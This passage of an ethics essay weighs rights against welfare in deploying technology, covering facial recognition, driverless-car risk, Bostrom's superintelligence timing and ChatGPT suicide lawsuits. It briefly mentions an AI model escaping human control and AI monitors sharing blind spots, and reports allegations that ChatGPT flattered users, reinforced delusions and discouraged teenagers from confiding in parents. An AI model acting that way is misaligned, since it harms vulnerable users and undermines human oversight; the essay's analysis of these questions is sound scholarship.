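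The complaint is fair about the last stage, but a measure must pass the earlier stages first. In the benefits office, the necessity stage may reject automation with human review in favour of the form-only system, even though the form-only system would produce 100,000 fewer points of total welfare. Choosing by total welfare could never give that result. Absolute rights are never balanced, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights says that any limit on a right must respect its essence. This is also why full automation failed before anyone had to weigh its benefits.

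A greater practical worry is who does the weighing. In London, the authorising officer belongs to the force that wants to use the cameras, and courts usually hear only the few cases that somebody can afford to bring. As Thompson and Carlo's case shows, the judges then consider only the arguments the claimants make. Outside checks can help. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, audited five police forces' use of facial recognition and made 107 recommendations, as Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff* reports. The forces accepted all of them at least in part. Such an audit can establish whether a force keeps data too long or trains its staff badly, but it is less suited to deciding whether anyone should scan faces in the street at all.

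### Rights against companies

Human rights law developed to restrain governments, which can imprison people and are hard to avoid. Shops cannot imprison people, and their customers can go elsewhere, but their use of face recognition can still harm customers. *Facial Recognition in Shops*, a 2026 article by SmarterArticles, describes two cases. Staff at a Sainsbury's supermarket in south London ordered a man to leave and took his shopping after a face-recognition alert about somebody else. He had to send his passport and a photograph to the system's supplier to prove he was not on its list. Sainsbury's apologised and offered him a £75 voucher. Another man learned that a B&M store had barred him for stealing £75 worth of goods, although he had only bought a £7 packet of cat treats on that visit. The supplier blamed human error in both cases.

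The Convention does not directly bind these shops. If they were in the EU, Article 27 would not require them to assess the effects on fundamental rights, because they do not provide a public service. They must still obey data protection and equality law, and a government may breach its own duties if it leaves people unprotected from each other.

Side constraints have no such gap, since they apply to everybody. But they also protect the shopkeeper, who on Nozick's view may decide whom to admit and may require a face scan. The shop may not deceive people about the scan or treat an innocent customer as a thief. This position is reasonable when there is another shop nearby, but less convincing if every supermarket in a town shares a watchlist, because a person on it by mistake may have nowhere to buy food and no way to clear their name. A company with that much power over people has much in common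 with a state and ought to offer them something like a hearing.

### The people a veto would leave unprotected

In *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, Metropolitan Police commissioner Mark Rowley says the technology is taking thousands of dangerous and wanted offenders off London's streets. If he is right, forbidding it would allow those offenders to harm some people. These victims' injuries would be just as real, though they could not complain as Thompson did because they would never learn that a camera might have saved them. A utilitarian sees no moral difference between harming them and choosing a rule under which other people harm them.

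Defenders of side constraints do see a difference. The police are responsible for what they do to Thompson in a way that they are not responsible for what a criminal does, and without that distinction they could justify detaining almost anyone if the statistics were good enough. This argument is persuasive when the interference is severe, but much less so when the interference is a scan that lasts a moment and leaves no trace, and the harm it might prevent is rape. Someone who would forbid the scan even then needs to explain why the right is so strong, beyond pointing out that it is a right.

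A veto also seldom forbids a deployment's aim. If Croydon's cameras were prohibited, the police could still search for the same people in other ways, or ask a court for permission to look for a particular man at a particular station. The loss from a veto is the difference in value between the forbidden system and the best permitted one. The benefits office, for example, loses one point per claimant by leaving the records alone.

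The office could reduce even that drawback by letting claimants choose whether to link their records. Privacy is a right that its holder can waive, so a claimant who wants a more accurate decision could agree to the linking. That choice is only free if those who refuse get a decision just as quickly and the office does not treat their refusal as a sign of fraud. The office would also need the consent of anyone who shares the claimant's bank account.

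## Imposing risk on people who did not choose it

Claimants can agree to let an office read their bank records, but nobody asks pedestrians before a driverless car turns into their street. The car will probably never hit any of them. In most deployments, as in this one, the deployer changes many people's chances of being hurt without knowing who, if anyone, will be hurt.

A utilitarian multiplies each possible harm by its probability. In many technical fields, this product is now the standard meaning of "risk", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007). Risk is harder to handle in a rights-based approach. If any chance of wrongful injury violates a person's rights, nobody may drive a car. But if only the injury itself violates a right, a deployer who risks people's lives does nothing wrong until somebody gets hurt, and rights give no guidance when the deployer has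 to decide.

### Where a risk becomes a wrong

Nozick, who treated rights as side constraints, saw a difficulty with counting a risky act as a violation only when the harm multiplied by its probability is large enough. Stealing a penny violates its owner's rights, so his theory sets no minimum size for harms that are certain. It therefore has no principled way to set one for harms that are only possible.

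The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson pointed out that anyone who lights a gas stove to make coffee imposes a tiny risk of death on the neighbours, who never agreed to it. Lighting the stove is still permissible, whereas playing Russian roulette on a neighbour is wrong even if the chamber turns out to be empty. The two acts differ enormously in the probability of death and also in the reasons for acting, and it is hard to say how much of the moral difference comes from each.

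Nozick considered allowing some risky activities if people compensate those they hurt. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, quotes Nozick's definition of full compensation, which leaves the victim "no worse off than he otherwise would have been". A payment can do that for a dented car but not for a death. People may also live in fear of an injury even if they know somebody would compensate them for it.

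Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, starts from a right not to be exposed to risk. Others may override this right if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that benefits the exposed person. For example, neighbours who all cook with gas endanger one another, but each benefits from cooking with it. A factory whose fumes endanger a village does not meet this condition if the villagers get nothing from it, however much everyone else gains.

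The weak point in Hansson's condition is how widely to define the system. The factory's owner could say that the villagers benefit from industry as a whole, and under so wide a definition almost any risk would meet the condition. The condition only constrains deployers if they must show a benefit from this practice or from closely related ones.

### Prospects beforehand and injuries afterwards

Contractualists, who follow T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, also consider people one at a time. They hold that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject every principle that would allow it, and that the strongest individual complaint normally decides the question. When outcomes are uncertain, they disagree about whether to judge a complaint by each person's prospects before the act (*ex ante*) or by the position of whoever ends up hurt (*ex post*).

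Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the first view. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's main case before attacking it. A virus will kill a million children unless they get one of three vaccines:

- The first saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs.
- The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.
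- The third saves 999,000 children and is certain to fail for 1,000 others, whose names are known.

If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the second vaccine is worth 9.99 to each child and the first only 8, so any parent would choose the second. About 1,000 children will die, but their parents will have had the best available gamble. That justification doesn't apply to the parents of the 1,000 named children who would die under the third vaccine, so Frick would use the first rather than the third. Someone who judges ex post would also use the first rather than the second, because some child is practically certain to die under the second.

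*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) explains a problem with each view. Most public policy is hard to justify if we judge it by outcomes, since nearly all of it hurts somebody. But if we judge by prospects instead, it is unclear how contractualism differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

The difference matters when a deployment redistributes risk. Suppose a city of a million people, 100,000 of them regular cyclists, can replace its human drivers with one of two driverless fleets. Risk here means a person's yearly chance of serious injury.

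| | Risk to a cyclist | Risk to anyone else | People seriously injured each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 200 in 100,000 | 100 in 100,000 | 1,100 |
| Fleet A | 100 in 100,000 | 50 in 100,000 | 550 |
| Fleet B | 300 in 100,000 | 20 in 100,000 | 480 |

Fleet A halves everyone's risk, so both Frick and Hansson would allow it. Some of the 550 people it injures, say 150, would not have been injured by human drivers. The change leaves them worse off, but the city acted in their interest as much as anyone's. Someone who judges ex post can accept fleet A too, because some people suffer grave injuries with or without it, and Scanlon lets the number of people affected break a tie between equally strong complaints.

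Fleet B injures the fewest people, so a utilitarian will choose it if the injuries are equally bad. It lowers the average risk from 110 in 100,000 to 48 but raises a cyclist's risk by half. Compared with fleet A, fleet B adds 200 in 100,000 to each cyclist's risk and takes only 30 in 100,000 off everyone else's, so Frick would choose fleet A. Hansson would reject fleet B unless the city did something for cyclists, such as building protected lanes. Judging ex post, by the victims rather than by each person's prospects, could favour fleet B if the injuries are equally grave and numbers break the tie, so looking at prospects protects the minority better in this case.

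Frick's rule can also protect the minority too much. Suppose fleet B were the only alternative to human drivers. It would raise each cyclist's risk by 100 in 100,000 and lower everyone else's by 80 in 100,000. Under the rule, human drivers would stay, and there would be 620 more serious injuries a year than with fleet B. Frick concedes a similar problem in a mining case, where the money needed to rescue one trapped miner could instead cut the risk of death for 1,000 others from 3% to 1%. The rule favours the rescue, although spending the money on safety would save about 20 lives. Frick would let other moral principles override the rule in that case. Rüger doubts that a theory has much value if other principles must override it whenever it gives the wrong answer.

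### Not knowing who will be hurt

Rüger mainly objects that Frick's view gives too much weight to ignorance. Suppose a computer failure erases the names of the 1,000 children for whom the third vaccine will fail. Each child now seems to have a 0.1% chance of dying, just as with the second vaccine, so Frick must allow the third vaccine even though the same children will die.

The objection matters to deployers because a company that has never tested its cars around cyclists can honestly tell every resident that, as far as it knows, their own risk will fall. Frick's partial reply is that ignorance excuses the decision only if finding out would be a greater burden than anyone could reasonably demand. Sorting crash tests by type of road user is a small burden, so the company would have no such excuse.

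The invented benefits office has the same problem. Automation with human review raises the small group's average welfare, so the risk might be in each claimant's interest if none of them knew whether they would cope with the online form. But someone who has never used a computer already knows they would struggle with it. The 1,200 additional people who could not claim unaided are more like the named children than like children taking an equal chance, so the office cannot tell them it acted for their benefit.

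Endörfer raises a separate objection about compensation for injuries. Suppose Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, loses an arm to debris from an aeroplane. He is one of ten million people living under flight paths, each with a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury. The airlines could pay $500,000 to everyone who is hit, or 50 cents to everyone at risk. Each person's expected payment is the same, so someone who looks only at prospects has no reason to insist on paying the injured. But giving Jeb only 50 cents after he loses an arm would be callous. A deployer whose system improves everyone's prospects should therefore still arrange to compensate the people it injures, even if nobody was at fault.

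### What the driverless-car figures cover

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the crashes it must report to the federal road safety regulator with police records of crashes by human drivers in the same counties, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts every crash in which one of its cars hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault.

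| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

These cars look much more like fleet A than fleet B, since cyclists and pedestrians benefit at least as much as anyone else. The fall in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

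Waymo raises its figure for human drivers' injury crashes because police never hear about an estimated 32% of them. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. The choice of baseline matters more, because Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk drivers and those in old cars. This comparison is right for judging whether the fleet makes today's streets safer, but a passenger who would otherwise have hired a sober driver in a new car probably gains less. The data also include no driving in snow, are not adjusted for time of day, and cover too few miles for a separate result on deaths.

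An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller gain, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers did, but in Austin they had more. Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. The two Austin results could both be correct, because they cover different periods and kinds of crash.

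None of Waymo's figures cover freeways. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three drove into an active construction closure on Route 101. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the problem had persisted despite an earlier restriction and corrections after similar incidents in May. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*, 2026). Its cars kept running on city streets. California's restriction stays in place until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action, according to Technopolis News.

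Road workers are in the same position as the cyclists in the invented city. Even if driverless cars crash less on freeways overall, a worker whose own risk has gone up still has an objection. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* quotes the department calling the incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety". A utilitarian would also want to know how many freeway crashes the cars had been preventing, but Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles to tell. Because that number is unknown and the hazard keeps recurring, suspending the service on freeways while leaving the rest running is easy to defend on either approach.

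### Deploying early, and choosing victims

In 2017 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, modelled the effects of allowing driverless cars in the United States when they were only slightly safer than human drivers, and of waiting until they were nearly perfect. Early deployment generally saved more lives in the model. Waymo cites the study as a reason not to wait.

Suppose human drivers in a region kill 100 people a year. Today's driverless cars would kill 90, and after five years of improvement they would kill 20. Deploying now instead of waiting for the better cars saves 10 lives a year for five years, or 50 in all. If experience on the road also brings the better cars forward by a year, that saves another 70. But if an early disaster provokes a ban that keeps the better cars off the road for a year, 80 more people die, which is more than the 50 saved by starting now.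 The case for deploying early therefore depends on how much engineers learn from public roads and on how people react to failures.

Hansson and Frick can accept early cars that lower everyone's risk, even though those cars will kill some people whom human drivers would not have killed. But the cyclists still have a complaint if the cars lower only the average risk.

A German government ethics commission addressed the same question in 2017. It would permit automated cars only if they were expected to do less harm than human drivers, and it would let programmers write general rules that reduce the number of injuries. But it would forbid selecting victims in an unavoidable crash by personal features such as age or sex, or offsetting one victim against another. It also said that those who create the risk must not sacrifice people who have no part in it. These rules would allow fleet A but forbid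 programming a car to swerve into a bystander on the pavement to avoid five people in the road.

The commission's distinction resembles Frick's. It permits reducing everyone's risk before anybody knows who will be hurt, but not picking a particular person to be hurt. Rüger's objection applies here too, because a general rule that reduces injuries may foreseeably lead to the death of someone who would otherwise have lived. It is also unclear whether fleet B would count as a general reduction in injuries or as a sacrifice of the cyclists.

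### A small chance of catastrophe

Car crashes happen often enough for statisticians to count them. A company that releases a frontier model, one of the most capable AI systems of its time, can impose a different kind of risk. The model might help someone make a biological weapon, or it might escape human control. A catastrophe of either kind probably won't happen, but if it does, it could kill everyone, including people who never used the model.

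If releasing a model has a 1% chance of killing all 8.3 billion people alive, the expected toll is 83 million deaths. Judging ex post handles this case badly, because Endörfer's version gives a harm its full weight only if somebody is almost certain to suffer it. The complaints of people injured by a fleet that is sure to injure a few then count in full, while the model's developer can discount the complaints of everyone it might kill, because there is a 99% chance that it harms nobody. Someone who judges by prospects at least sees that each person faces a 1% chance of death, ten times the risk from the second vaccine, and can ask what each gets in return.

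The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that each might get a great deal. The paper concerns AI powerful enough to cure diseases and reverse ageing, which is more than any particular release today offers, and it considers only people who are already alive. Without such AI, Bostrom supposes, they have 40 years left on average. With it, their chance of dying in any year would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that launching it kills everyone, an immediate launch raises life expectancy when

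(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the size and value of the gain. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. If people valued each future year 3% less than the one before, it would be about 44%, even with the full 1,400 years.

A limit of 97% is a reason to prefer launching now to never launching, but a developer can also wait. Bostrom's models weigh the safety gained by waiting against the deaths in the meantime. Suppose a year's work would cut the risk at launch from 20% to 18%. The chance of success would rise from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of one in 40. In the model, one person in 40 dies each year, so the gain and the loss roughly cancel. It would clearly be better to wait if the year's work cut the risk from 50% to 45%, and to launch if it cut the risk from 5% to 4.5%.

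The model's death rate overstates the harm of waiting in the short run. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population, while the model uses 2.5%. At the actual rate, cutting the risk from 20% to 18% easily justifies a year's delay. Over several decades the model's average is more reasonable, because people now alive will grow old.

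In many cases, Bostrom prefers developing the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers can make the fastest progress on safety once they have the actual system to test. The launch date should also depend on the test results. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into secret programmes or to less careful developers.

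The economist Charles Jones (2024) studied a related choice, in which a utilitarian planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. As Bostrom summarises it, the answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If people who are already comfortable gain little from more wealth, they have little reason to risk their lives for growth. If the AI also lowers death rates, the planner accepts far more risk, because extra years of life do not lose their value in the same way.

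Neither calculation settles whether the company may go ahead. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, but patients normally decide whether to have an operation, whereas this surgeon would operate on everyone, including those who refused. Bostrom also argues that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch than those who are young and comfortable, which is why priority weighting usually favours haste. The developers may gain unusual profits and glory. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole. A company's willingness to run the risk is therefore weak evidence that others ought to.

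In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for speeding up AI, and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom replied in an online discussion of the paper that it examines one component of ethics and does not give an all-things-considered view. The paper leaves out future generations. If their existence counts, extinction would mean losing far more than the remaining lives of people now alive, and even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction.

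### Fixed limits on risk

A regulator could instead set a level of risk that no developer may exceed, whatever the expected benefits. Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, treats a one-in-10,000 yearly risk of death as roughly the most that an industrial activity may impose on a member of the public. Releasing an AI system with a 1% chance of killing everyone within a year would impose 100 times that risk. Such a limit works like a numerical side constraint. Nozick's objection that the number is arbitrary still applies, but an arbitrary limit can protect people better than no limit, as speed limits do.

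The greater difficulty is measuring the risk, because there is no record of past catastrophes from which to calculate the probability of the next. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argues that for non-experts, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. Suppose a developer's analysis puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis is badly mistaken and the true figure is one in 100. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000, almost all of it from the possible mistake.

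Adding safeguards may help less than it appears to. If three safety valves each fail one time in 1,000, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion only if they fail independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a single fire could destroy all three. Three AI systems that monitor a fourth may all miss the same problem, particularly if the same company trained them on similar data.

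Because of these difficulties, AI developers have mostly set thresholds for a model's capabilities rather than for the probability of disaster. If tests show that a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company must add specified safeguards before release. Capabilities are easier to check than probabilities, but the threshold limits the risk only if the tests reveal what the model can do and the safeguards work.

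Bostrom's argument suggests another objection, that a fixed limit ignores what people lose by waiting. If a release would save millions of lives, a rule that blocks it at a risk of two in 10,000 but allows it at one in 10,000 can do great harm. The amount of harm depends on how long the developer needs to meet the limit. If a technology would end almost all deaths, delaying it by a month would give each person, at the current death rate, an average chance of about 0.06% of dying before it arrives. Even on Bostrom's terms, the delay is worthwhile if a month's work lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.06 percentage points, and most releases offer far less benefit from coming sooner.

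Risk also accumulates across releases, even when each one stays within a set limit. A hundred releases, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe, together carry a risk of about 1%. To protect the people exposed, a regulator would have to cap the combined risk from all developers and decide how much of it each developer may impose.

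## Small benefits to many, grave harm to a few

Most AI systems that harm people harm a few at a time, while helping many others a little. A general-purpose chatbot saves hundreds of millions of people some time and effort. Some of its users are thinking about suicide, and several families say it made things worse for a relative who died. Whoever deploys it has to decide whether enough small benefits can outweigh a grave harm to one person. Philosophers call this the problem of aggregation.

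### Jones and the World Cup

The best-known case is Scanlon's, quoted in *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006). Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station and is giving him very painful shocks. Freeing him means turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury will not get worse if he waits. Scanlon would free him immediately, however many people are watching, because no single viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as Jones's. Bertram, writing during that year's tournament, doubted that many people outside the Harvard philosophy department would agree.

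A utilitarian adds up the viewers' annoyance, so with a large enough audience Jones has to wait. The total also depends on how good the football is, and *Moral categories and consequentialism*, an essay on an online forum, asks whether a slow, low-scoring match should change what we owe him. One reader replies, citing the philosopher Derek Parfit, that the case is no objection to consequentialism as such. Parfit thought we could explain our sympathy for Jones by the fact that he is so much worse off than the viewers. That is a reason to give extra weight to the interests of people who are worse off, though a large enough audience would still outweigh him.

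A utilitarian can also ask what happens if the choice recurs. Suppose there are a million such accidents, and each of a million people is Jones once and a viewer every other time. If the station always stops the match, each person avoids an hour of pain but misses about 250,000 hours of football, or more than 28 years. Everyone might well prefer to endure the hour of pain when their turn came. Scanlon's defenders can accept this, because each person then has a serious complaint of their own about the interruptions, whereas in the original case no viewer loses more than fifteen minutes.

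John Taurek went further than Scanlon in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). Six people will die without a drug. One needs the whole supply, and each of the other five needs only a fifth of it. Taurek would toss a coin, because each person stands to lose only their own life and nobody suffers five deaths. Van Gils (2019) separates this number problem, where the harms are equal, from the aggregation problem, where they are not. Most philosophers think Taurek was wrong about equal harms. If we toss a coin between saving one person and saving two, the second of the two can complain that their presence made no difference. For someone who agrees with Taurek, even proof that a chatbot prevented more deaths than it caused would not settle whether to deploy it.

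### Adding up only the claims that are close enough

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, looks for a position in between. Many people would let one person die to keep a large enough crowd from spending the rest of their lives in bed, but would not let anyone die to spare a crowd of any size a trivial harm. Voorhoeve's principle, which *On Limited Aggregation* sets out step by step, fits both judgments:

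1. Everyone whose welfare is at stake has a claim to help.
2. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off they would be without help.
3. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
4. The right choice satisfies the greatest total of the claims that count.

Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, suggests deciding which claims are strong enough by imagining each person asking to come first. We could sympathise with someone who cared more about avoiding a lifetime in bed than about saving a stranger's life, but not with a viewer who cared more about seeing the end of the match than about Jones's release.

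The main objection is that adding claims to both sides can reverse the result in a strange way. Suppose a claim counts if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim, and a rescue team can reach only one of two collapsed buildings. The numbers in brackets show the strength of each claim.

| | West building | East building | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 1,000 broken wrists (6 each): 6,000 | 10 lost legs (50 each): 500 | West |
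| Second report adds | 2 deaths (100 each) | 1 case of total paralysis (90) | |
| Claims that now count | 200 | 590 | East |

The second report strengthens the case for going West by adding more people with worse injuries, yet the team now goes East. This is because one person in the East faces paralysis, and a broken wrist no longer counts when compared with that.

Joe Horton calls the problem a "fatal dilemma". In *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, Hart explains that some versions of limited aggregation let a losing group win even though it gains fewer and weaker claims than its rival does. Other versions let two losing groups win once they are combined. Hart replies that the dilemma is neither fatal nor a dilemma. A defender could also say that the reversal follows from the reason for limiting aggregation, since preventing a thousand broken wrists may be a good enough reason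 to give someone who will lose a leg, but not someone who will never move again. This explains the reversal but doesn't make it much easier to accept. The change is at least less sudden in versions where a claim loses weight gradually as the gap between it and the competing claims grows. The difficulty arises when both sides include claims of several sizes, as they do with chatbots.

### OpenAI's estimate of users in crisis

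OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have a conversation containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, that came to about 1.2 million people a week, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07%, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, so the figures cannot be added together.

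The estimates are rough, and OpenAI warns that they may change materially. It also says it has to tolerate false positives to find enough of these rare conversations. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 would produce 800,000 false positives a week from 800 million users. It would also miss people who never said what they were planning.

The share may also have changed since. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that use was still growing in June 2026, so the same 0.15% would now mean more people. The figure counts people in distress who talk to ChatGPT, most of whom may have been in distress before they opened it, so it does not estimate how many people ChatGPT has harmed.

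### What the lawsuits allege

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI for wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him (Watwe, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. The company told the court that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025).

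Other families followed. In early 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped 13 cases together, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave users information about how to harm themselves. In April a federal judge refused to halt a separate case about a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). Both rulings were procedural, and neither judge decided whether ChatGPT had contributed to a death.

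State governments have taken a different legal route. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI, four months after Florida did. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they mainly accuse the company of calling its product safe when it was harmful. They also accuse it of designing ChatGPT to flatter users and imitate human emotion to make people depend on it, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Arizona also alleges ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing information with their parents. Because these are consumer protection cases, the states can probably win by showing that OpenAI misled people, without proving that ChatGPT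 caused any particular death.

In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competitors lack, and that no system can be perfect. It also says that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity. But a few teenagers could spend hours on it every night without raising the average above 15 minutes, and the lawsuits are about those few.

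It is for the courts to decide whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths and whether OpenAI deceived anyone. OpenAI accepts that its models sometimes respond badly to people at risk and has published figures on how often they do so in tests. At first, it had little idea of the scale of the problem. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm.

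### Evidence that chatbots help

The best evidence of benefit comes from a chatbot built for therapy. Heinz and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of Therabot, developed at Dartmouth College, with 210 adults. After four weeks, the symptoms of users with depression had fallen by about half on average, and users had improved more than people on a waiting list. But the researchers had designed Therabot for therapy and monitored its conversations, so the trial is a poor guide to how a general chatbot affects people who use it unsupervised.

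Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot. Thirty of them volunteered that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. If even a few of the thirty were right, the benefit is as serious as the harm in the lawsuits. But the survey reached only people who were alive and still using Replika, and it had no comparison group. Other surveys, including one of 499 US adults cited in EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*, cover people's reasons for turning to chatbots for support. They show that many people want this kind of help, but not that it works.

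### Why nobody can do the subtraction

Knowing whether ChatGPT causes more deaths than it prevents requires knowing how many of the same people would have died without it, and nobody observes that. A chat log can show that the chatbot said something terrible, but not what the person would have done that night with a search engine or with nobody to talk to. When a conversation persuades a suicidal person to wait until morning, there is no death for a coroner to record or a family to sue over. The harms are therefore much easier to find than the benefits, even if the benefits are larger.

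Overall suicide statistics can hardly show whether a chatbot causes or prevents deaths. Suppose ChatGPT's 800 million users die by suicide at about the world's average rate, roughly nine in 100,000 a year. Then about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect, and some would have talked to it shortly beforehand. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the rate by 1%, it would cause or prevent about 720 deaths a year. National suicide rates often change by more than 1% from one year to the next for other reasons, so neither effect would be visible in them.

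A company could learn more by giving a new safeguard to a random half of its users first, then comparing how many in each half contact a crisis line. To measure deaths, it would have to link chat accounts to death records, which raises a privacy problem like the one the benefits office had with its health records. Withholding a safeguard that probably works is hard to justify for more than a few weeks, but a short comparison is better than never finding out whether it works.

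### Which benefits count against a death

On Voorhoeve's principle, the time that users save on emails and homework carries no weight against a death. The principle could still permit the deployer to keep the chatbot, because some users who benefit have claims that are just as strong, namely those it talks out of suicide and perhaps those it tells to see a doctor in time. The decision then depends on whether the chatbot prevents more grave harm than it causes, which the evidence doesn't establish either way.

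If the answer were unfavourable, the principle would seem to require withdrawing the chatbot, however useful it was to everyone else. But the same reasoning would forbid driving for pleasure, since driving kills some people. The usual reply is to judge the decision by each person's prospects beforehand. An ordinary user can reasonably accept a minute risk for a small gain. This defence does not work for people who are already suicidal, because their prospects are different. The company can often identify such users from what they type.

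### Withdraw, restrict, redesign or compensate

**Withdrawal** is hard to justify on utilitarian grounds. If each user gains a hundredth of a point a year on the benefits office's scale of 0 to 100, 800 million users gain 8 million points. If each death loses 50 years at 70 points a year, or 3,500 points, the chatbot could cause about 2,300 deaths a year before the harm outweighed the benefit. That would raise the suicide rate among users by about 3%, an increase that might not be visible in the statistics. Many people will find it appalling to trade 2,300 lives for a little convenience, and limited aggregation explains why. A utilitarian would also reject the trade if a safer design kept most of the benefit.

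An age limit would protect the youngest users but also deprive them of any benefit from the chatbot. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) compares keeping teenagers off AI until adulthood to keeping an earlier generation off the internet. In August 2026, OpenAI chose a partial restriction. It now moves anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17, or whom its software judges to be under 18, to a version with stronger protections, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

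Within two months, the child safety group Common Sense Media had tested this version and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). An age limit also does nothing for adults in crisis. A utilitarian would compare how teenagers fare with and without the chatbot. Someone who starts from rights can accept more restriction for a 13-year-old than for an adult, because the child is less able to judge the risk.

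**Redesign** has the widest support. OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians and estimated in October 2025 that responses falling short of its standards had become 65% less common in conversations about suicide and self-harm. On test conversations that OpenAI chose for their difficulty, its automated graders rated 91% of the new model's answers as meeting the standard, up from 77%. Because the tests were unusually hard, the remaining 9% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails the 1.2 million people. OpenAI also set the standards itself, and the clinicians who rated the answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

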